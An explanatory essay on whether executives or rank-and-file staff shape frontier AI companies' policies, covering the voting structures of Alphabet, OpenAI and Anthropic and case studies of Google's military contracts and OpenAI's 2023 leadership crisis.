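# Who changes AI companies' policies: executives or rank-and-file staff

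## Who decides in an AI company, and how influence can be measured

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American examples are Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their policy choices, meaning decisions about what to build, release, sell, fund or promise, affect people well beyond their own staff. Since 2018, staff have repeatedly tried to change those choices through petitions, open letters, resignations and union drives. In several of these episodes, the company afterwards did roughly what the staff had asked. It is harder to establish that the company acted because they asked, since the executives may have wanted the same thing all along, or a customer, a rival or a government may have forced the decision.

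The word "executives" covers the chief executive, founders who still work there, chief scientists and anyone else with authority to commit the company, including a little-known vice-president who can sign a contract or block a release. Rank-and-file staff are the employees without that authority, however famous or well paid, such as a researcher who earns several million dollars a year but can do neither.

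### Who can commit the company

In an American corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors and vote directly on a few large matters, such as a merger. The board supervises the business and hires a chief executive, to whom it delegates the authority to sign contracts, allocate budgets and approve releases. The chief executive can let subordinates make these decisions. Employees have no vote as employees. They may own stock, but at all three companies a small group holds the deciding votes.

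Google's parent company, Alphabet, has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B ten and Class C none. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held 52.7% of the votes in April 2026, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis compiled from the company's filings. Both sit on the board with the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C stock, so an engineer at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, gains no votes from that stock, however much they accumulate. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board asked shareholders to approve 200 million more Class C shares for staff pay, which they did.

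Outside shareholders have little more influence. They put ten proposals on the June 2026 ballot, four of them explicitly about AI, and all ten failed. A proposal to give every share an equal vote won 31% support, but the same analysis estimates that about 96% of the votes outside Class B favoured it, assuming every Class B holder sided with the board.

At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The Foundation owned about 26% of the corporation after the restructuring of October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, but its control comes from a special class of share. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI,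 the nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

These powers are strong on paper, though there is some disagreement about their limits. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a group of critics of the restructuring, reads the nonprofit's right to dismiss directors as non-exclusive, so that someone else, presumably the other stockholders, could dismiss them too. The larger doubt is whether the nonprofit's directors would use their powers. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards as virtually identical at the time, with nonprofit directors who largely deferred to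 the chief executive, Sam Altman. The memorandum addresses this a little by requiring the chair of the safety committee to stay off the corporation's board and giving OpenAI a year to find one more nonprofit director who would do the same. A handful of directors could therefore stop a release over Altman's objection if they were willing to.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, with an unusual voting structure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two shares with special voting rights. Founder LLC, owned by the seven co-founders, holds one, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds the other and uses it to elect a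 majority of the board, now four of seven directors. When Anthropic set up the trust, the trust chose one of five directors and was to gain a second and a third over time or as the company raised money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, does not control Anthropic on his own under this arrangement. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, citing the final prospectus, explains that each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and that if no majority forms, the special share is generally voted in proportion to public shareholders' votes. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and would have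 to install directors who were prepared to do so. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on the board committee that handles nominations, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* A stock exchange would not normally allow this, but Anthropic's status as a "controlled company" permits it.

Anthropic is also the only one of the three companies with a class of shares reserved for staff. Class E shares carry no economic rights, but they give employees other than the founders a vote on specified protections. Those employees cannot use that vote to choose directors or approve a contract.

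Two founders can overrule the chief executive at Alphabet, a nonprofit board can at OpenAI, and a trust and a committee of founders can at Anthropic. All three structures give ordinary employees nearly the same powers, and any changes staff make to policy come through means other than a formal vote.

### Four levers, and the price of leaving

Enforcement power is the authority to make a decision take effect, for example by signing a contract, allocating computing power or blocking a release. Executives and the directors above them hold it, while rank-and-file staff by definition do not.

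Voice means trying to change a decision by speaking up, inside the company or in public. Everyone at the company can do this, but not on equal terms. A chief executive who dislikes a policy can object in the meeting where it is decided, while an engineer may have to write a memo, and risks their career by going to a newspaper.

Staff can also act collectively, through petitions, unions, strikes and joint resignations. These draw their force from the number of people who take part, although the law limits who may unionise and what a union may bargain over. Executives sometimes sign the same petitions, but they can usually order at least part of what the petition requests.

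The fourth lever, technical leverage, is influence that comes from doing work the company needs and cannot easily get from someone else. Staff hold most of it, but very unevenly. Someone who can fix a failing training run on a hundred thousand chips has a great deal, while a recruiter has almost none. Technical leverage can also shrink as AI does more of the work. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That may make ordinary programmers easier to replace without doing the same for research directors with rare skills.

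The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who dislike what an organisation is doing can either leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice), and that the two interact. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation loses the critics who would have pressed it to change. Loyalty, in Hirschman's account, delays exit and so gives voice time to work. A resignation from an AI company can therefore add to the pressure for change or end it, depending on whether anyone who stays takes up the argument.

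Two things discourage employees from quitting. The first is stock. AI companies pay much of a salary in shares that vest, meaning that the employee gains ownership in stages over several years and forfeits the rest on leaving. Someone who resigns one year into a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years forfeits $3 million. When Anthropic listed, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while most existing holders had to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An employee who quit during that wait would keep any vested shares and sell them later. Cash from early sales makes it easier to quit on principle. But the stock was priced at $83 and opened at $111.50, so employees who quit would forfeit about a third more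 money for each unvested share.

The second is immigration status. Workers on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled employees, may stay only while an employer sponsors their job. After leaving a job, they generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Such workers can be as scarce and sought-after as any colleague and still find resigning in protest far riskier. Shareholders at Alphabet's 2026 meeting asked for a report on how immigration policy and H-1B fees affect the company's operations. The board replied that the report would constrain how it managed its workforce and expose sensitive data, and the proposal won under 2% of the vote.

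People who resign in public are therefore an unrepresentative sample of those who object. They are more likely to have vested shares and a right to stay in the country that does not depend on the job.

### Three views of who decides

One view is that executives decide and everyone else only advises. Executives sign the contracts and control the budgets. They also choose whom to hire, so even a workforce with strong opinions is partly one they selected. Nothing in the three companies' structures lets staff force an outcome, and on this view a company gives in to a petition only because an executive judged that best. Executives at Anthropic speak as if the choice were theirs. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems for as long as safety required, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to the Hindustan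 Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But a formal right to decide may matter little if nobody will carry out the decision.

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that power rests with the people who build the models because so few people can do it. It cites an accomplished technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The essay acknowledges that the number has since grown, but says standout researchers still earn $5 million a year or more and a laboratory that loses them may not recover. It also argues that building a model involves many people and thousands of small choices about what to test, what to prioritise and whom to recruit, more than any executive can supervise, so a few committed employees can influence the result without staging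 a protest.

The best single example for this view is OpenAI in November 2023. The board fired Altman, as it had every legal right to do, but reversed itself after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, recounts the episode through a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. The episode shows that staff can defeat a board, but it is less clear that they can defeat a chief executive, since here they were supporting one. The Brookings essay also acknowledges that there may be no employee who could stop a release alone, that leaders control the enormous sums spent on training, and that when people resign in frustration, others take their places, often with similar ideas.

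A third school holds that executives and staff both overestimate their influence, because competitors, investors and governments leave them little room. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories acknowledge that no company can realistically slow down alone. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them go slowly rather than race, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. In that position, it hardly matters whether executives or staff are more worried.

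Anthropic's financial commitments further constrain its decisions. At its listing, it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion was due within twelve months, roughly a year's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The company also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, which gives it some freedom in the short term, but the commitments make a long voluntary pause hard to finance. Fried and Reiter offer a warning from the ice-cream industry. In 2021, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's refused to renew the licence of its Israeli partner, over the objections of the parent company, Unilever. Unilever then gave the partner the rights in perpetuity. Governments can be just as firm. OpenAI completed its 2025 restructuring only on terms it had agreed with two state attorneys general.

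This third view explains why the companies resemble one another better than it explains why they differ. Anthropic faced the same rivals as other frontier laboratories, yet it called for a coordinated global pause mechanism in June 2026, before any of them did. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that its founders have also ensured that public investors cannot outvote them, and that Anthropic warned in its filing that its decisions may conflict with shareholders' financial interests. Competition seems to limit a company's options, but the people inside still have some choice within those limits, and the first two views disagree about which people make it.

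### Why influence is hard to see

Suppose staff petition for a policy and the company adopts it. The natural conclusion, that the petition worked, can go wrong in several ways.

Executives may have agreed with the staff from the start, which makes it hard to tell whether a petition like *Pacing the Frontier* influenced them. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording, and that he had already discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. If OpenAI now slows down, its employees' signatures may not be the reason.

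Executives may also concede before anyone protests. One of the failed proposals at Alphabet's 2026 meeting asked the board to write oversight of AI into the charter of its audit committee. The board opposed it, arguing in part that it had already created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the only proposal that can be said to have influenced the company. That may be right, but the timing is equally consistent with the board anticipating the demand and with it wanting the committee for its own reasons. Staff influence is just as hard to identify when an AI company quietly declines a project because a manager guessed how the engineers would react. Staff may have the most influence in such cases, even though there is no petition to show it.

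Public disputes can give a misleading picture of how often staff win, because some disagreements stay private. Imagine 100 disagreements between staff and executives, of which 40 become public, and staff win 10 of the 40. Press coverage would show a success rate of 25%, whatever happened in the other 60. If staff won all 60 in private because their managers found them persuasive, the true rate would be 70%. If they lost all 60 and let the matter drop, it would be 10%.

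### The counterfactual test

A better measure of influence compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a company has a 0.6 probability of dropping a controversial contract if nobody objects, and a staff petition raises it to 0.8. If the company then drops the contract, the petition's contribution is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, even though the staff got everything they asked for.

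Suppose 100 companies each receive a petition to drop a contract, and 80 drop it. If 60 of those would have done so anyway, the petition changed the decision at 20, assuming it never made a company less willing to act. It therefore caused only a quarter of the apparent victories. Now suppose the companies are more reluctant, and the petition raises the probability of dropping the contract from 0.05 to 0.25. The increase is again 0.2, but three-quarters of the petitions fail, and an observer might call the tactic useless. Yet 20 of the 25 successes happen because of the petition. Pressure on a reluctant company can therefore matter as much as pressure on a willing one, even though it appears much less effective.

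Nobody observes the 0.6, so one has to estimate it from what executives said before the dispute began, what similar companies did without a petition, and what else was happening that month. These estimates are rough, and one careful person could put the figure at 0.4 while another puts it at 0.7. The method is still disciplined because it requires naming a figure and applying the same test to executives. A chief executive who announces a safety measure deserves credit for the difference between that outcome and what another person in the same job, with the same rivals and staff, would probably have done.

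Six questions supply the evidence for such an estimate in any given case:

1. Who asked for the change? A demand that began with staff is better evidence of staff influence than one that an executive drafted and staff then signed.
2. Where did the executives stand at the start? Their earlier statements and decisions give the best guide to how likely the company was to act anyway.
3. What changed? A cancelled contract or a rewritten rule counts for more than a promise to consult, and a narrower version of the original plan lies somewhere between.
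4. What did it cost the company? Giving up a large sale, or a lead over a rival, is hard to explain unless something pushed. A free concession might have come without any push.
5. What else could explain it? Candidates include a lawsuit, a regulator, bad publicity, an investor, a competitor's move, or a project that was failing already.
6. Did it last? Executives can wait for attention to fade and then reverse a concession, and by that time many of the people who won it may have left.

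## Google staff and military contracts, 2018 to 2026

In September 2017, Google took on part of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The software labelled buildings and other objects in the video so that Air Force analysts could find targets more quickly. Google worked as a subcontractor to a Virginia company, ECS Federal, and many of its employees did not learn of the project until late February 2018. By early June, after a petition and about a dozen resignations, the company had promised not to renew the contract and published a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

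In April 2026, staff petitioned against another, much broader military contract, and Google signed it anyway. Sundar Pichai was chief executive both times and the staff used much the same tactic, so neither is likely to explain the different outcome.

### The Maven protest

The 2018 petitioners asked Pichai to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work. Gizmodo (2018) counted nearly 4,000 signatures in May. Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported more than 4,000 by early June, and a source quoted by Firstpost put the number above 4,600, with at least 13 resignations. Gizmodo described these as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some of those leaving objected to AI in drone warfare, while others had lost confidence in how executives listened to staff. More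 than 700 academics also signed a letter against the contract.

Executives defended Maven at first. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, spoke in favour of it at a staff meeting soon after the news broke, and later helped to host debates with speakers on both sides. At a meeting in April, according to a Defense One report relayed by Fortune (2018), she said she was sorry that Google had signed the contract before writing ethical principles for such work, and promised that it would take on nothing similar until it had them. But in May the company was still defending the project, and Gizmodo judged that the protest had done little to change its position.

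On June 1, Greene told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 with no follow-on. The organisers emailed the signatories that afternoon to celebrate. They had won less than they asked for, since Google kept working on Maven for another nine months. Greene (2018) answered the calls for cancellation in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, writing that Google Cloud "honors its contracts". The Intercept (2018) reported on the day of the announcement that the company had also not promised to stay out of other military AI work.

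### What the concession cost

Greene had told employees that Maven was worth "only" $9 million. The day before she announced the decision, The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported higher internal figures. Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, had written in September 2017 that Google would receive $15 million over 18 months and that spending would rise to $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept read the $250 million as revenue Google expected for itself, though Black's sentence could also refer to the whole programme's budget.

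Google could afford to lose the money. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in $31.1 billion in the first quarter of 2018 (Alphabet, 2018), or about $14 million an hour. The existing contract, which Google completed anyway, was worth roughly an hour of revenue, and a year of the hoped-for expansion was worth about 17 hours.

Maven also mattered as a way into larger contracts. Black called it "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, and described the faster security certification that came with it as "priceless". Google was competing for two of those larger contracts, JEDI, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and DEOS, worth $8 billion. Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) described Google as unlikely to win either, even before the protests, because rivals had more experience with the older systems that government agencies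 use. Even so, if the dispute cut Google's chance of winning JEDI by five percentage points, the expected loss would be $500 million, more than 30 times the value of the Maven contract.

But the protest would have caused some of that loss even if Google had not given in. In April, a senior defence official called the company's internal divisions "baggage" that made it a less attractive partner. By June, executives could no longer both keep Maven and show the Pentagon a quiet workforce, so they had less to lose by conceding than they would have had in March.

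### A pledge with exceptions

Google published its AI Principles on June 7, 2018. They listed four kinds of application that the company would not pursue:

1. technologies likely to cause overall harm;
2. weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
3. surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
4. technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

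In the same document, Google said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The second rule might not have excluded Maven. Google had always maintained that its software only flagged images for human review and that the work was "non-offensive". By that description, the software's main purpose was to label objects, and somebody else decided what to do about them. The petitioners would have answered that finding targets directly facilitates injury. Under the principles, Google's executives would settle such arguments, and staff had no vote or right of appeal. The principles also included a general commitment to adapt the company's approach over time.

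The organisers had anticipated this. In their celebratory email, they told the signatories to look closely at how Google would govern the principles and to make sure that "we are not cut out of the process".

### What became of the win

Google kept its promise not to renew the Maven contract, but it did not cut every tie with the project. In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email from Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, saying that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. That summer, some employees complained that Google was still getting AI to the Pentagon and the police by supporting other firms that supplied it, according to The Intercept (2019). Palantir, a data-analysis company that does extensive military work, eventually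 took on Maven, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme.

Google also made it harder for employees to organise. In 2019 executives ended the weekly staff-wide meetings, restricted access to internal documents and discouraged political discussion at work, as Fortune (2019) reported after the company fired four employee activists that November. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026), in an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the company also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She thought Google had learned to do this from Maven.

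In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. The protesters believed that Israel was using the technology to harm Palestinians. Google denied this and said the contract did not cover military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. It kept the contract. It fired about 50 people, according to a count by the activist group No Tech For Apartheid in Axios' *Google fires more employees over protest of cloud contract with Israel* (2024). That count may be slightly too high, because the workers' complaint to the National Labor Relations Board, as described by Claims Journal, alleged that about 50 people had been either fired or placed on leave. Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity inside its buildings.

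Google might have treated 50 employees who signed a petition more gently than it treated those involved in the sit-in. But that month Pichai also told all employees, in *Building for our AI future*, that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". In 2018, a Google spokesperson had called conversations with employees about military AI "hugely important and beneficial".

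The written pledge outlasted the open meetings. It was still on Google's website on January 30, 2025 (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*). On February 4, the company removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should cooperate to support national security. Google said it would instead judge each project by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks, and would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

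A ban on weapons work gives employees a definite rule to cite when they think the company has broken its word. Under the new approach, they can only argue that executives have weighed the benefits and risks badly. Still, the ban lasted six years and eight months, which is a long time given that executives could have withdrawn it at any time.

In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. It told the government that it lacked the resources, but internal records showed that the decision followed an ethics review, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. There was no public petition against the project. The reviewers may have objected on principle, or someone may have wanted to avoid a repeat of Maven.

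### The 2026 letter and the classified contract

By early 2026, Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, which handle sensitive work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, later said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. In February, staff at several AI companies signed a joint letter about the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic.

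On April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking the company to refuse all classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that the signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. Some of them may have had the authority to make commitments for Google in their own areas, but they evidently lacked the authority to stop this contract.

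The letter made a practical argument as well as a moral one. Classified networks are cut off from the internet and from outside companies, so Google would be unable to see what the military did with Gemini. The signatories reasoned that Google could not enforce limits on use it could not monitor. They worried particularly about lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but said their concern went further. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) quotes them as saying that rejecting all classified work was "the only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated with such harms.

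Google amended its existing Pentagon contract that same day to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. Under the contract, the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

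Legal experts thought these terms were weaker than those OpenAI had accepted a few weeks earlier. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Beatrice Nolan that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, also seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its agreement and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

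The protest continued after Google signed the agreement. About 1,000 people had signed the letter by May 4, and DeepMind employees in London sought union recognition. Google's management told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to. A DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously said that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement, and that many colleagues still did not know about it. The researcher no longer hoped to stop the contract and wanted staff to use "the little leverage that exists" to get more transparency.

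### Why the results differed

The two disputes differed in at least six ways that might have affected the outcome. The headcounts in the table are for all of Alphabet, and the 2026 figures come from the first-quarter results that Alphabet (2026) published two days after the letter.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 of 85,050 employees (4.7%) | 600 to 1,000 of 194,668 employees (0.3% to 0.5%) |
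| Contract value | $15 million over 18 months, with hopes of $250 million a year | Up to $200 million |
| Rivals | Amazon and others had competed for the work | OpenAI and xAI had signed similar deals, while Anthropic had refused |
| Government | Pentagon officials wanted Google but did not punish it for leaving | The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused |
| Growth in workforce over the previous year | 15% | 5% |
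| Treatment of dissent | Executives hosted debates about the contract | Google had closed internal forums and fired about 50 people over sit-ins |

The share of employees who signed was roughly ten times as large in 2018 as in 2026. To match it, the 2026 organisers would have needed about 9,200 signatures. But the Maven petitioners had months to collect theirs, while Google signed the 2026 amendment on the day the letter arrived, so executives cannot have been reacting to the final count. They may have expected a weak response, though, and their earlier decisions had made one more likely, since people who have lost their mailing lists and have not heard about a contract are unlikely to sign a letter against it. The share also doesn't show who signed. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that the signatories included hundreds of AI researchers,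 who are harder to replace than most of Google's employees.

Money explains very little of Google's decision to sign a classified AI deal with the Pentagon. The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Alphabet was by then earning about $51 million an hour, so the maximum was about four hours of revenue. Relative to the company's size, that was less than the annual revenue its sales team had hoped Maven would eventually bring in. If Google could give up Maven's prospects in 2018, it could have given up this deal too.

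Rivals were willing to do the work in 2018 too, so they mattered less than Google's defenders might suggest. Black described the competition for Maven as a five-month race among "AI heavyweights", and once Google left, the Pentagon found another supplier. By 2026, however, Google no longer stood out. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms, and OpenAI had already faced a customer boycott and a public row over its own deal. The DeepMind researcher suspected that Google was hoping people had moved on.

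The government's behaviour is a stronger explanation. In 2018, Google risked losing future contracts if it withdrew. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the Pentagon ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Similar treatment could have driven customers well beyond the Pentagon away from Google Cloud, which took in $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The threat had limits, because a federal judge had blocked enforcement of the designation and the Defense Department was still using Anthropic's models in late April. Still, an executive deciding whether to refuse in 2026 would have had to consider the prospect of years of litigation, which nobody at Google had to do over Maven.

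This threat cannot explain why Hassabis and Manyika abandoned Google's weapons pledge, because they did so in February 2025, a year before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. They cited geopolitics and the spread of AI, and had already concluded that Google should do more national security work. The 2026 signatories therefore faced executives who had made up their minds, whereas in 2018 Google had no settled policy and some of its senior people had doubts. Jeff Dean, then its AI chief, was willing to sell services such as Gmail to the military but had reservations about autonomous weapons.

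The labour market probably played some part, but its role is easy to exaggerate. Laura Nolan said that layoffs, cost-cutting and employers' hopes of replacing engineers with AI had weakened the position of staff across the industry. Alphabet cut tens of thousands of jobs, yet by March 2026 its workforce had reached a record size (AdExchanger, 2026). It was growing more slowly than in 2018, so an engineer who quit had less reason to expect an easy return. But resignations had never threatened Google through numbers alone. A dozen people left over Maven when the company was adding about 11,000 a year. Their departures hurt Google because of how they looked to potential recruits and the press, and the resignation of a well-known DeepMind researcher could have the same effect in 2026.

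The effect of Google's readiness to dismiss protesters is harder to assess. The Nimbus firings probably discouraged sit-ins and may have discouraged some signatures, but more than 600 people still signed, including senior managers with much to lose. Losing places to organise seems to have weakened the protest more than fear did. The most likely explanation, on the available evidence, is that executives now wanted the work and had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing it, while staff had too little time and information to build a comparable protest. Two cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed. A petition with 9,000 signatures might have delayed the deal or improved its terms, even if it could not have stopped it.

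### Did staff win in 2018?

The main evidence that staff forced the decision is what executives wanted beforehand. The cloud division had competed for months to win Maven, expected it to grow, and saw it as a route to much larger contracts. Greene defended it in public and in private. If nobody had objected, Google would very probably have renewed the contract. A reasonable guess is that it would have had a 10% chance of leaving, or perhaps 20% if one thinks that Dean and other doubters would have prevailed by themselves. Since Google did leave, pressure of some kind accounts for most of the result.

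Some of that pressure came from the press. Months before the petition, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, had warned colleagues in an email that the contract would be "red meat to the media". The leaked emails appeared on May 31 and Greene announced the decision the next morning, so embarrassment may have settled the matter. But the influence of the press is hard to separate from that of the staff, because reporters relied on internal documents and on employees who were willing to talk, and much of the story was that Google's own engineers were in revolt. Without the staff, the story would have been about a small subcontract that the company described as harmless.

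Another reading is that executives made a cheap concession they could later take back. They let the contract run to its end, so Google lost only the work that might have followed, and they wrote principles broad enough to permit a good deal of military work. When they wanted more freedom, they deleted the list. This reading is weakest in calling the concession cheap. Google's sales team thought it was giving up $250 million a year and a better chance at contracts worth billions. Salespeople tend to be optimistic about their own deals, and Google was never the favourite for the largest ones, but executives could not have known in 2018 how little the decision would cost.

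Each reading is partly right. Staff were probably decisive in ending Google's contract for Maven, and that decision held. Executives always decided how to interpret the promise about future work, and in 2025 two of them replaced it in a blog post.

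## OpenAI's leadership crisis of 2023 and its restructuring of 2025

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the company's staff threatened to resign unless he was reinstated, and he was back within five days. They were supporting an executive, whereas Google's staff had been trying to stop something their executives wanted. In the spring of 2025, a much smaller group of former OpenAI employees opposed Altman over a restructuring plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan.

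People cite the 2023 leadership crisis far more often than the 2025 restructuring as evidence that staff hold the real power in an AI company. The restructuring is a better test, because this time the chief executive and the protesters wanted different things.

### Five days in November

OpenAI's board had six members at the time. Three worked for the company: Sam Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports from later trial evidence that Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document on Thursday, November 16, dismissing Altman.

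The next day, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would run the company until the board found a successor. The directors' only public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of his removal moments before it happened, according to Farrow and Marantz's *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (2026). Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chair, resigned that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

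Over the weekend the directors discussed Altman's return with him while also looking for a replacement. Sutskever testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that the board held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and putting Anthropic in charge. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, and practical obstacles on Anthropic's side soon ended it.

Late on Sunday, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft hired Altman that same night, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also offered to hire every OpenAI employee.

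On Monday, staff sent the directors a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported more than 730 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 staff (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), and the directors were still refusing the demands.

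The directors gave way on Tuesday night, though not on everything. Altman's side had first demanded that every director resign, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*. By holding out, the old board kept D'Angelo on the board, gained some say over the new members and secured an independent investigation. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined.

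### Why the threat was credible

Employees who resign on principle usually give up unvested shares, and some risk losing the right to stay in the country. In November 2023, OpenAI employees could have resigned without facing most of these consequences.

Microsoft's offer covered every OpenAI employee, recruiters as well as star researchers, so staff no longer had to fear unemployment. Microsoft was also large enough to sponsor visas, and people who moved would have kept the same boss and most of the same colleagues.

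The shares probably mattered more. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was close to a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell stock worth millions. After the firing, Thrive paused its investment and signalled that it would go ahead only if Altman returned, according to Farrow and Marantz. Stock normally ties people to a company, but here it gave employees a reason to sign the letter, because someone with $2 million of shares to sell could expect the money if the board gave in and might get much less if it did not. Some employees did fear losing the sale, according to a Slashdot digest of a 2025 account of the crisis. Sutskever, who also owned shares, testified that he had not worried about his.

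If only 50 employees had left, OpenAI could have replaced them, and they would have forfeited their unvested stock. But the departure of 747 would have left the other 23 holding shares in a company with almost nobody to train its models. Each signature therefore made staying less attractive, which made other employees more likely to sign and the threat to leave more credible.

Nobody knows how many of the signatories would have left. They said only that they might, and some would surely have hesitated to join a corporation with more than 200,000 employees.

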